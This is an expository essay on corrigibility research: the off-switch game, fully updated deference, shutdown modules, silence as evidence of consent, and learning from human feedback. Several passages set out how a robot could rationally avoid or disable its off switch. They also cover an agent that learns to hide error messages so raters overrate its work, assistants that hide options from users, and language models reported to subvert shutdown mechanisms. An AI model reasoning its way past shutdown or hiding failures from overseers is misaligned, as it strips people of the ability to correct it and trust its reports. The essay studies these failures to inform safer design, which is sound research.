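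The off switch lets the person reject a plan but not suggest a better one. If the robot ignores good evidence about her tastes, it will propose the wrong hotel, and she will reject it and end up with no hotel. The loss was greater when the robot had more plans to choose from. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, so designers need to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately.

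### Learning without letting the person decide

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from what she does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the robot had another way to learn, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself.

The hotel example shows why. If Harriet's decisions are noisy, with β = 10, waiting for her is worth 16.5. If Robbie could read everything she has ever written about hotels and work out exactly what this one is worth to her, deciding without her would be worth 18, because Robbie would book every good hotel and no bad ones. Robbie would still be learning from Harriet, but would no longer have a reason to let her decide. If she were perfectly rational, Robbie would lose nothing by leaving the switch on.

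The Arbital wiki page *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. It describes an AI that considers three rewards, each with a one-third probability of being the true one. The AI starts pursuing the first, then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It infers that the first reward is wrong and now gives each of the others a probability of one half.

At this point the AI may have a good reason to let the programmers shut it down. They know which of the two rewards is right, while the AI could only pursue a compromise. Even if the programmers are much less capable than the AI, they may do better by pursuing the right goal than it would by pursuing a poor compromise.

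But the AI may do better by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it knows which reward is right, and then pursuing that one. Once it has learned everything it can, it is "fully updated" and no longer has a reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

If designers tried to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn any more from people, they would also remove its reason to defer. The AI defers only because it believes that what people do depends on the true reward, and that belief lets it learn by watching them. Without that belief, it would learn nothing from seeing programmers walk towards the switch.

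The objection is about a machine that has finished learning and is still wrong. Arbital accepts that a machine that has learned the true reward has no need to defer, because nobody would want to correct it. If designers knew how to write a prior that was sure to lead the AI to the true reward, they could let it learn and act.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It isn't sure what that colour is, so it has a reason to ask. But if it is uncertain only about the colour, no answer will make it stop making paperclips.

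Russell expects machines to remain uncertain because people's preferences change and are hard to infer from what they do. That answers part of the objection, since new preferences give a machine something new to learn. But an uncertain machine defers to a person only if it expects the person's decision to reduce its uncertainty. Arbital points out that a machine will average over whatever it can't find out, and then act as if it had a fixed objective. Whether fully updated deference is dangerous therefore depends mostly on whether the machine's prior would lead it to the right answer.

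### When the robot's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a machine can fail to be corrigible. A corrigible machine lets people correct it or shut it down. It shouldn't try to stop them from pressing the off switch or to make them press it, and any machines it builds should obey shutdown commands too.

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The risky action is therefore worth 2 if the parameter θ is 0, and −50 if θ is 1. The person knows θ, but the robot considers 0 and 1 equally likely. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead.

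With the wrong formula, the risky action seems to be worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes that action whatever the person tells it and whatever it infers about θ. In 5 per cent of cases the formula is wrong and θ is 1, so the robot loses 50, which lowers the expected score by 2.5. Since the largest possible gain is 2, the expected score is negative no matter what the person does.

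An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. With the wrong formula, the robot still estimates that going ahead is worth at least 2, while shutting down is worth 0. It is uncertain about θ, as Russell recommends, but the error is in the formula, which it treats as certain. Theorem 1 doesn't apply, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person's reward are correct. Carey notes that an error in the prior could cause the same failure.

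The result improves if programmers build the robot so that it has to obey a shutdown command. The person can then order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A working robot follows the first order and earns 1, while a faulty one ignores it, then shuts down and earns 0. The expected score is 0.9.

However, if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the switch works, it will. Carey considers two ways to prevent this. One is to give the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then it shuts down even when it is working properly. The other is to give it exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing. The robot then doesn't avoid the switch if doing so would reduce its reward, but it does if avoiding the switch brings even a small benefit.

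Testing the robot's model against the person's orders can also fail. In one proposal, a robot follows orders for a trial period and then acts on its own only if its model predicted those orders well. But if its world model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, its predictions will seem perfect during the trial, and afterwards it may perform the bad action every time.

In principle, a prior that covered every possible reward and every possible error would avoid these failures, but no real machine could do the calculations. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that overrides the rest of the system. The robot should have no incentive to remove the module, even if its reward function, prior and list of actions are all wrong. This requirement is much weaker than requiring all three to be right.

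### When a robot might reject free information

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the robot may refuse to defer even without a programming error. Theorem 1 assumes that the robot maximises expected utility, that it is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that Harriet's response gives it access to her actual preferences.

Designers might have good reasons to drop the first assumption. They might want a robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as the Lavaland robots did, or one that doesn't assign a precise probability when it has too little evidence. Good's theorem doesn't hold for either robot. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence that is usually right, because the evidence might mislead it.

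The second assumption fails if the robot assigns any nonzero probability to updating incorrectly. In some situations, it will then rationally refuse free information because it might draw the wrong conclusion from it. A sensible robot would allow for such mistakes, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical machine can malfunction.

Neth's third argument is the most worrying in practice. Suppose again that the hotel is worth between −10 and +90, but Harriet's answer might not reflect what she prefers, because Robbie mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of this is above about 1.2 per cent, Robbie does better to book without asking.

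Even at an error rate of 2 per cent, if Harriet rejects the hotel, there is still about a 16 per cent chance that she would like it. The hotel would be worth 45 on average if she liked it and −5 if she didn't, so booking it against her answer has an expected value of about 2.8. Robbie would lose nothing by hearing her answer, but it would book whatever she said. Deferring differs from learning because a robot that defers gives up the option of ignoring the answer.

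Neth accepts that Robbie is right not to defer in this case, provided its prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to keep people safe even if designers couldn't specify the right reward function, and now its success depends on specifying the right prior, which may be just as hard.

Neth argues that even if failures of this kind are rare, one could be enough to cause irreversible harm, as in Russell's example of a robot carrying out a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange. There is also little reason to assume that the failures would be rare, because people often give misleading signals about what they want. This objection is strong against the word "guaranteed", but weaker against the claim that uncertainty makes deference more likely, which Neth doesn't dispute.

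### People who can't compare the options

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, defend a version of the original result and reply to Neth. In their game, the person first tells the robot how she ranks some options. The robot uses this to estimate what she wants, then either makes a change, leaves things as they are, or proposes the change and lets her decide. They found four cases:

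| | The robot is certain | The robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The person is rational | deferring ties with the best alternative | deferring is always best |
| The person makes mistakes | deferring is never best | it depends on the numbers |

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's reward never deferred. Three robots that kept track of their uncertainty, using approximations to Bayes' rule of varying accuracy, each deferred in some cases and made similar decisions overall. Exact updating is intractable, but the researchers argue that approximate updating is much better than ignoring uncertainty.

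They also argue that the person has no reason to lie to a robot that is trying to maximise her reward. This argument covers deliberate deception in a two-player game, but not self-deception. They model mistaken answers as noise, which puts the robot in the bottom right-hand cell of the table, where it may or may not defer. Neth's main conclusion therefore stands. They acknowledge that how an AI should keep updating its beliefs over time is still an open problem.

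Their most original result is about people who seem irrational but aren't. Suppose Harriet cares about both quiet and location, and her options are a quiet hotel on the edge of town and a noisy one in the centre. She may have no settled way of trading quiet against location. If Robbie makes her choose, she might give more weight to quiet on Monday and to location on Tuesday, and so reverse her choice.

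Benavoli and colleagues proved that if she varies the weights at random like this, her choices look almost exactly like those of someone with a single reward function who makes mistakes. These apparent mistakes are largest where the options involve a real trade-off, and they make her seem less reliable to Robbie. If Robbie is also certain about what she wants, it has a reason to stop deferring to her, even though she has made no real mistakes.

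This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people usually have to pick one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say they can't compare the two, and having the machine learn several reward functions for each person instead of one. With both changes, no other move is better for the robot than deferring to a rational person. This result is somewhat weaker than the earlier one, because the robot may be unable to rank its own moves.

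In this version, the person keeps things as they are unless the robot's plan is clearly better. The robot can no longer conclude from a press of the off switch that its plan is bad for her, because she may also press it when she can't compare the plan with what she has.

### Making deference a separate goal

In the off-switch game, the robot defers to the human because it is uncertain what the human wants, and it stops deferring when it calculates that it can do better by acting on its own. Some researchers would rather make deference a goal in itself and rank it above the task.

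Benavoli and colleagues explain why a bonus for obeying a shutdown command isn't enough. A robot with enough tasks to finish could eventually earn more by ignoring the command than the bonus is worth. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, since adding infinity to the value of every task makes them all equal. They propose that the robot instead rank its options first by whether they comply with the command, and consider the task only to break ties. They cite experiments in which language models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

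Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, develops the idea in more detail. The robot has five goals, in order of priority:

1. Wait for the person's approval, without acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only what is true.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task well.

Each goal has a weight, and the value of the task has an upper limit. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. In the hotel example, where a booking is worth at most 60, the penalty for booking without asking would have to be larger than anything Robbie could gain by it. Nayebi proved that a robot that maximises the weighted total of these goals always waits, leaves the switch working and tells the truth, even if the person is irrational or the person and the robot have different information. If the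 robot learns the five goals imperfectly from data, the probability of a violation stays below a limit that depends on the size of the errors.

This avoids the objections that depend on the robot's confidence, because Robbie gets its reward for waiting whether it is 90 per cent or 99.9 per cent sure that Harriet will like the hotel. But it also removes the judgement that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the toddler's car to have. Nayebi's robot would wait for the toddler's approval as readily as for an adult's, so the designers have to decide in advance who gets the switch. They also have to measure honesty and irreversible effects well enough to train on them, and Nayebi says this will take richer data for agents that work for hours with software tools.

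Nayebi proved that deference and benefit are logically independent. A robot can defer perfectly and still do harm if the person approves one bad plan after another, and a robot that never asks can happen to do good. To guarantee that the person benefits on balance, Nayebi relies on a result from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023). The result requires that the robot obey a shutdown command and that shutting down at the start not be harmful on average. The person must also be vigilant, meaning she presses the switch whenever what she has seen and heard makes the plan look worse than shutting the robot down.

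## What a silent person must know, notice and be able to do

In the off-switch game, the person hears the robot's plan, knows what it is worth to her and can reach the switch. Real people often lack at least one of these advantages. Suppose a robot announces, while its owner is asleep upstairs, that it is about to recycle the papers on the kitchen table. She will say nothing, whether the papers are old newspapers or her tax return.

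Silence is evidence that a person accepts a plan only if she would probably have acted had she objected. That requires five things:

1. She knew what was about to happen. An owner who sees the robot pick up the papers may think it is going to wipe the table.
2. She noticed in time. The sleeping owner didn't, and nor did someone who reads the robot's message an hour later.
3. She could have stopped the plan at a tolerable cost. If the off switch is broken, she can't stop it at all. An employee who sees a scheduling system about to make a mistake may be able to stop it, but keep quiet because her manager chose the system.
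4. She understood the consequences. If a machine shows her a 400-page plan for rebuilding a power grid, she may raise no objection because she can't follow it.
5. She acts when she objects. Three housemates may all dislike what the robot is doing while each waits for another to speak up.

### How much a silence is worth

A machine rarely knows whether all five conditions hold, but it can estimate how often the person would let a bad plan through. Suppose a plan is good with probability 0.6, like Russell's hotel booking. Harriet never stops a good plan and always stops a bad one that she notices. If she notices with probability n, Bayes' rule gives

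P(good | silence) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − n))

| Chance that Harriet notices | Probability that the plan is good, after silence | Average value of the hotel, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 17.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.625 | 11.25 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 10 |

If Robbie assumes she notices every plan when she notices only one in ten, it will be certain that every plan she lets through is good, but 37.5 per cent of those plans will be bad.

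Silence can be weak evidence even when each condition is likely to hold. If each of the five conditions holds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five hold only 59 per cent of the time. Harriet's silence then raises the probability that the plan is good to about 0.79.

Repeated silence adds evidence only if the reasons for it vary. If Harriet has a fresh 50 per cent chance of noticing each time Robbie announces the same plan, five silences raise the probability to 0.98. But if Robbie may have been sending every message to an old address, five silences provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 0.75.

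The effort of intervening has a different effect. Suppose Harriet notices everything, but pressing the switch takes effort worth 5 points to her. She presses it only if the hotel is worth less than −5, so if she stays silent, its value could be anywhere from −5 to 60. The probability that the hotel is good is 60/65, or about 0.92, and its average value is 27.5. If pressing takes 20 points of effort, the probability falls to 0.75, the same as when she misses half of all plans. However, she still stops any hotel worth less than −20, whereas an inattentive Harriet lets through half of even the worst ones.

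The small effort of complaining deters people more when little is at stake. If Harriet values the way Robbie folds the towels at either 1 or −1, and the effort of complaining at −2, she will keep quiet in both cases and Robbie can infer nothing. One complaint would be worth the effort if Robbie folds towels every day and Harriet expects it to learn from the complaint.

### Mistakes about what the person could have done

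In Jeon and colleagues' formula, a sleeping owner's choice set doesn't include pressing the switch. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when a machine gets the choice set wrong. In its example, a shop sells a cheap pack of peanuts in dull packaging and an expensive pack with fewer peanuts in flashy packaging. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. If a robot assumes she compared the two, it infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

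If a person does something the robot thought impossible, the robot can tell that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe policy. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied cases where the robot thinks the person's choice was possible but is wrong about the alternatives. They simulated people demonstrating routes through four grids containing lava, and gave the person and the robot's model of the person different random choice sets. They measured regret against a robot that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

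| Options the robot assumed | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| only some of hers | yes | 0.04 |
| all of hers and more | yes | −0.04 |
| some of hers and some others | yes | −0.001 |
| all of hers and more | no | 0.228 |
| some of hers and some others | no | 2.059 |

Most mistakes about which options the person had made no difference to what the robot did, and the median regret was zero in every group. When the best option was available to the person, assuming too few options tended to make the robot overconfident, and assuming too many tended to make it underconfident. The two mistakes had exactly opposite effects on regret, and Freedman and colleagues proved that these effects cancel out on average if the person would choose the same thing from either set of options and the robot is equally likely to make either mistake.

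In the worst group, regret reached 24.7. One simulated person in that group could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's model of her options left out the other bad route and wrongly included shorter routes with less lava. Her route was the worst option in that model, so the robot inferred that she liked long routes and lava.

A more realistic bias also misled the robot. In a separate test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as an endpoint. The robot assumed she had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. It therefore treated her not taking that route as a rejection, and its regret was 0.666.

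A robot should have some evidence that a silent person could have intervened, such as a reply from her a minute earlier, before it treats her silence as a choice. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large choice set, which is sensible for routes but not for silence. If a person had at least two routes to choose from, the one she chose is better than her worst option, which limits how wrong the robot can be when it assumes she had more. A sleeping owner can only do nothing, so a robot that assumes she could have pressed the switch will conclude that a bad plan is good.

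### Silence from someone who lacks a fact

An attentive person with a working switch may still let a bad plan through if the machine knows something she doesn't. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall. The operator can't see this. She values a safe retrieval at 430 and a hazardous one at −840, and she puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent. To her, the plan is worth

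0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = 49

so she lets it go ahead, even though stopping it would cost her nothing. She would intervene only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above about 34 per cent. The robot could ask her first, but asking costs 100 points and wouldn't change her mind. It goes ahead without asking.

Both would do better if they understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because they could then treat the question as a warning. In Tong's example, this is worth 96 points more on average than never asking. A robot that asked about every retrieval would lose this advantage, since the operator would learn nothing from being asked. Over many rounds, she may also learn how far to trust the robot's proposals by seeing how they turn out.

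### The partially observable off-switch game

Asking has a large downside in the warehouse, but a machine may have a reason to bypass a rational person even when asking has no downside. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original game's three moves and shared objective but lets each player see only part of the situation.

In one example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

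| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for her decision. She doesn't know which code it has, so she goes by the average score. On version 1.0 the average is −1, and she presses the off switch. On version 2.0 it is 2, and she lets the code run. The expected score is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

When the assistant has legacy code, she stops it on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and allows it on version 2.0, where it fails. Her silence would therefore show the assistant that the plan is bad. The assistant does better to run legacy code at once and wait only when it has modern code. This raises the expected score to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well.

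The user's reasoning is sound, but she has to give the same answer to two different plans. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would decide correctly every time, and the expected score would be 2. Garber and colleagues proved that a machine can always defer without loss to a person who knows everything it knows, even if neither knows the whole situation. If the machine knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer.

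It seems to follow that a machine should defer more as the person learns more, but this isn't always true. In another version of the example, there are three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely kinds of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant should always wait, and the expected score is 1. If she can see the whole number, she can use the switch to block code B on version 1.0, the only disastrous combination, and allow it on the other two versions. The assistant's best policy is then to wait when it has code B and run code A without asking. The expected score rises to 4/3, but the assistant bypasses her half the time.

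Giving the machine less information can also make it defer less. Better communication can have the same effect, unless the machine can pass on everything it has seen. In one constructed example, adding a single message to those the machine can send changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

If both players act as well as possible, more information or communication never lowers the expected score, but it can make the machine defer less. That would be harmless if the score covered everything the person cares about. Garber and colleagues point out that it may not, because reward functions can't express some human preferences. More information can also lower the score if the person ignores what she could learn from the machine's decision to wait. The examples prove that these effects are possible, but how often they occur in practice is an open question.

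### Hiding things for the person's benefit

A machine that shares a person's objective may have a reason to keep things from her if she sometimes makes worse decisions when she knows more. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) found three such reasons in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*.

The machine may need to pass on information it has. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. The assistant has data on which versions are compatible with her other software but can't tell her. It removes the incompatible ones from the list, and she picks one that works. If she knows that the assistant filters lists this way, the shorter list gives her more useful information than the full one. Emmons and colleagues proved that there is always a best pair of policies, one for the person and one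 for the machine, in which the machine doesn't reduce what the person can learn, provided she knows its policy.

An assistant may also interfere with what a person sees in order to learn what she prefers. In a second example, a user has to choose between two computers with ordinary processors, and her choice would reveal only a slight preference between two makes of chip. The assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary computer and one built for graphics chips, which matters much more to her. By making one of the first two computers look like a graphics computer, the assistant can find out which kind she prefers.

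The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two settings. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. She could learn which is better and by how much from a long manual, or only which is better from a short summary. If she is noisily rational, with β = 1, she earns about 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. She does worse with the manual because she often errs when she learns that the difference is only 1, whereas with the summary she always expects a difference of 4 and rarely errs.

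The first two reasons no longer apply if the person and the machine can tell each other everything they know instantly, effortlessly and without misunderstanding. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this will usually be possible, because messages take time to read and people may not understand them.

They also simulated a user choosing among five products. She could see part of each product's value, and the assistant could see the other part for some of the products. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the score. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also removed information that only she had. If she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which made the choice for her.

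Hiding options also affects any inference from what the user does next. She never saw the CUDA versions that the assistant removed, so she didn't reject them. A second system that assumed she had chosen from the full list would make the same mistake as the robot in the peanut example.

### Ratings from people who see only part of the work

Developers who train language models with human feedback usually assume that the people giving ratings can see everything that matters. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed that when raters can't, a standard training method rewards the model for work that looks good to them.

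In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages. If the second installation fails and the error doesn't appear in the log, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped that step or hid a failure. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, she prefers this log to one that shows an error, and the agent learns to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent gets a better rating by making the rater overestimate its work.

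A suspicious rater causes the opposite problem. In another example, the log normally shows nothing when an installation succeeds, but the rater suspects that the agent skipped it. The agent learns to print long reports that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work instead of discussing what to do next. They proved that if training produces a policy that looks best but isn't, it must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that looks worse. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and observations without random noise.

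Training can allow for what the rater doesn't see if developers know what she believes when she reads each log. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four cases where the standard method had failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one success to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same in the log whether or not the agent had discarded error messages. So even with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs, developers couldn't have learned from her ratings how much she would have minded the agent discarding them.

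An assistance game can instead give a machine an incentive to keep the user informed. Emmons and colleagues describe an assistant that finds error logging switched off, installs some software and leaves the user to decide whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. The assistant's best policy is to switch logging back on, because its reward depends on what happens to the user, not on what she thinks of the log.

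### Plans beyond human understanding

In all these examples, a person could judge the plan if she knew the missing facts. If a machine is far more capable than people, they may be unable to judge its plans even with the facts. Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, compares asking people about such a machine's decisions to asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it would rather eat or go to the park, but it has never been abroad. Even after the move, it will understand little of what happened and nothing of the alternative.

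In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants. In one version, the humans try to infer from the ants' behaviour what the ants would want if they understood what humans do. He links this to the proposal that machines should learn human preferences from behaviour. A council has to decide whether ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand it would be a very different creature. If the council decided to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them.

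The argument depends on how much more intelligent machines are than people. Conitzer accepts that if machines were only somewhat more intelligent, people could still contribute usefully with effort and help, but he doubts that progress will stop there. He finds it more realistic that a machine might be dangerous because it is far better than people at a few things, such as engineering, while its general understanding remains limited. He thinks it makes sense to work on current alignment methods for such machines.

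If the gap were as large as the one between humans and ants, silence would be worthless as evidence about any plan that people couldn't understand, because they would be equally silent about good plans and bad ones. A designer could restrict the machine to actions that people recognise, but that would rule out much of the help it could give. In another of Conitzer's stories, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus spreads, they lead infected ants away from their colonies but aren't allowed to develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

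## What silence has shown in practice

Some dog trainers teach mainly with treats and seldom punish, so a dog that gets no treat has probably done the wrong thing. If a trainer only scolds, a dog that hears nothing has probably done the right thing. The same difference appears when people train machines.

### Trainers who withhold feedback

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, asked people to teach an animated dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could then reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The program controlling the dog wasn't given the points' locations, so it had to learn the right direction for each one separately.

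In the researchers' model, the trainer first judges whether the dog's action was right, and makes a mistake with probability ε (epsilon). If she thinks the action was right, she stays silent with probability μ₊ (mu plus) and otherwise rewards the dog. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise punishes the dog. The likelihoods for Bayes' rule are then

P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε) × μ₊ + ε × μ₋

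P(silence | wrong action) = ε × μ₊ + (1 − ε) × μ₋

Suppose ε is 0.05, and the program starts out thinking that the action was as likely to be right as wrong. What it should infer from silence depends on the trainer:

| Trainer | μ₊ | μ₋ | Probability that the action was right, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewards and punishes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 |

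A reward or a punishment is equally strong evidence whichever of the three trainers gives it, so the program needs information about a trainer's habits only to interpret her silence.

*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) reports how often people trained in each way. The first trainers were volunteers, some of them recruited from dog-training forums. They mostly rewarded in 125 of their 227 sessions, both rewarded and punished in 93, mostly punished in 6, and hardly responded in 3. The researchers then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to do the same task. Of these 519 sessions, 86 per cent had both rewards and punishments, 11 per cent had mostly rewards, and 4 sessions had mostly punishments.

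Silence therefore rarely meant approval. Across both groups, trainers clearly favoured one kind of response in 194 sessions, and in 184 of those they were usually silent after mistakes. A program that took silence as consent would have misread the trainer in nearly all of these sessions.

A program can also learn the trainer's habits during training. Once rewards and punishments have shown the right direction for some points, it can check whether the trainer was silent more often after right or wrong actions there. In a study that 26 people completed, a program that did this learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for one that ignored silence. Nearly all the participants had some experience of training dogs, and people with that experience were more likely to rely on rewards, so the gain might be smaller with other trainers.

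If a program averages its rewards and counts silence as zero, an action that has earned praise loses value each time the trainer says nothing about it. One program in an earlier study worked this way and learned the whole task in 19 per cent of sessions. Another program, which ignored silence and used rewards and punishments as evidence in Bayes' rule, learned it in 53 per cent.

Loftin and colleagues used simulated trainers to find out what happens when a program misinterprets silence. The program had to work out which of 192 behaviours the trainer wanted in a grid world. The table shows the average number of steps it took:

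| How the program interpreted silence | Trainer mostly rewards | Trainer mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|
| inferred the trainer's habits | 69 | 76 |
| ignored it | 153 | 191 |
| as disapproval | 65 | failed in most runs |
| as approval | failed in most runs | 51 |

A program that had to infer the trainer's habits took only a little longer to learn than one that knew them from the start. Assuming the wrong habits was much worse than ignoring silence. When the trainer mostly punished and the program knew it, the program needed only about 11 explicit responses. As it improved, the trainer had less to punish, and the program could take her silence as confirmation that it was doing well.

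Trainers sometimes change their habits partway through training. In the first volunteer study, 6.9 per cent of sessions began with mostly rewards and ended with both rewards and punishments. Loftin and colleagues suggest that once the dog was usually right, these trainers began to single out its mistakes. Trainers also respond less as time passes. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the amount of feedback rose early in training and then fell sharply, which is one reason the researchers wanted programs to learn from trainers' faces too. A program that assumes fixed habits may therefore misinterpret late silences, when the trainer may be satisfied or just tired of pressing keys.

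### When silence seemed to mean approval

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite. They showed 26 people videos of the game Pac-Man and asked them to press one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. On average, people were silent 30 per cent of the time. A learning program then played 1,000 games, using their judgements to help choose its moves. It did better when it treated silence as approval.

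The researchers also had everyone judge the same games again, with the videos mirrored so they looked new. They told half the participants that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Even with judgements from the second group, the program performed better when it treated silence as approval.

However, the moves in the videos were better than random, and Pac-Man won some of the games. When the researchers labelled every move "good", the program did significantly better than when they labelled every move "bad", although neither set of labels contained any human judgement. So at least part of the benefit came from the quality of the moves rather than from what people meant by saying nothing. In terms of Bayes' rule, the prior probability that a move was good was already favourable. The cornfield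 dog, by contrast, had to learn from scratch, so many of its early moves were wrong.

Telling people that silence would count as approval made their judgements less useful, so a designer who announces such a rule can't assume that people will follow it well. On one board, the program averaged 354 points without a teacher, 413 with teachers who had no instructions about silence, and 371 with teachers who had been told that silence meant approval.

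Developers of language models have to interpret silence too, because users often carry on without saying whether an answer was good. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes a system in which a language model reads past conversations and labels each user's response as positive or negative feedback, with neutral as a third label in one version. The model has instructions to treat moving on to the next stage as a sign of positive feedback, along with words such as "good" and "yes", but to lean towards negative if the response sounds neutral. Moving on is better evidence than saying nothing, since a user who has stopped reading doesn't move on.

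### Robots that learn from interventions

A person supervising a robot car can take the wheel when it drives badly and otherwise leave it alone. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) treats both responses as feedback. The method is meant to avoid problems with two common ways of teaching a robot. A robot that learns only from an expert's demonstrations of good driving may get into situations she never showed it, and having her say what the robot should have done at every moment is impractical.

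Spencer and colleagues turn the expert's behaviour into constraints on the values the robot gives its actions. If she leaves the robot alone, its current actions should score above a threshold for "good enough". If she takes over, the robot's actions just beforehand should score below it, and her own actions show what to do instead. The robot adjusts its values to satisfy as many of these constraints as it can. In tests with a real and a simulated car, it learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of driving.

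When a supervising driver leaves the wheel alone, the robot learns only that its driving was acceptable, much as Robbie learns from Harriet's silence only that a hotel is worth more than nothing. But the driver's inaction is good evidence of this because she is watching the road, can take over at once, and has a strong reason to act if she objects, since a mistake might cause a crash.

A person supervising a robot may wait before taking over. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Biyik, 2025) models when people intervene and what they do when they take control, and uses this to train a robot on both the interventions and the moments when nobody stepped in. Korkmaz and Biyik note that the model considers only the current situation, whereas people may let a robot fail for a while if it can still recover. A few seconds of silence could therefore mean that the person has noticed the problem and is waiting to see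 what the robot does about it.

*MILE* also assumes that people accurately predict how the robot will behave. If a supervisor left the wheel alone because she wrongly expected the car to brake, the car would interpret her inaction as approval of its speed.

### Choosing one kind of feedback over another

A person who responds to a robot in one way is still silent in others. To model this meta-choice, Jeon and colleagues have her choose twice. She first picks a kind of feedback, then a particular response of that kind. The first choice follows the noisily rational rule:

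P(kind of feedback | reward) ∝ exp(β₀ × expected reward from using that kind)

Here β₀ measures how well she chooses between kinds of feedback. It is separate from the β for each kind, because someone may know that she should correct a heavy robot arm and still push it clumsily. Suppose β₀ is 1 and, under one hypothesis about her true reward, correcting the robot would be worth 3 points more on average than using the off switch. She would then choose the off switch about 5 per cent of the time, so if she does use it, that hypothesis becomes much less likely.

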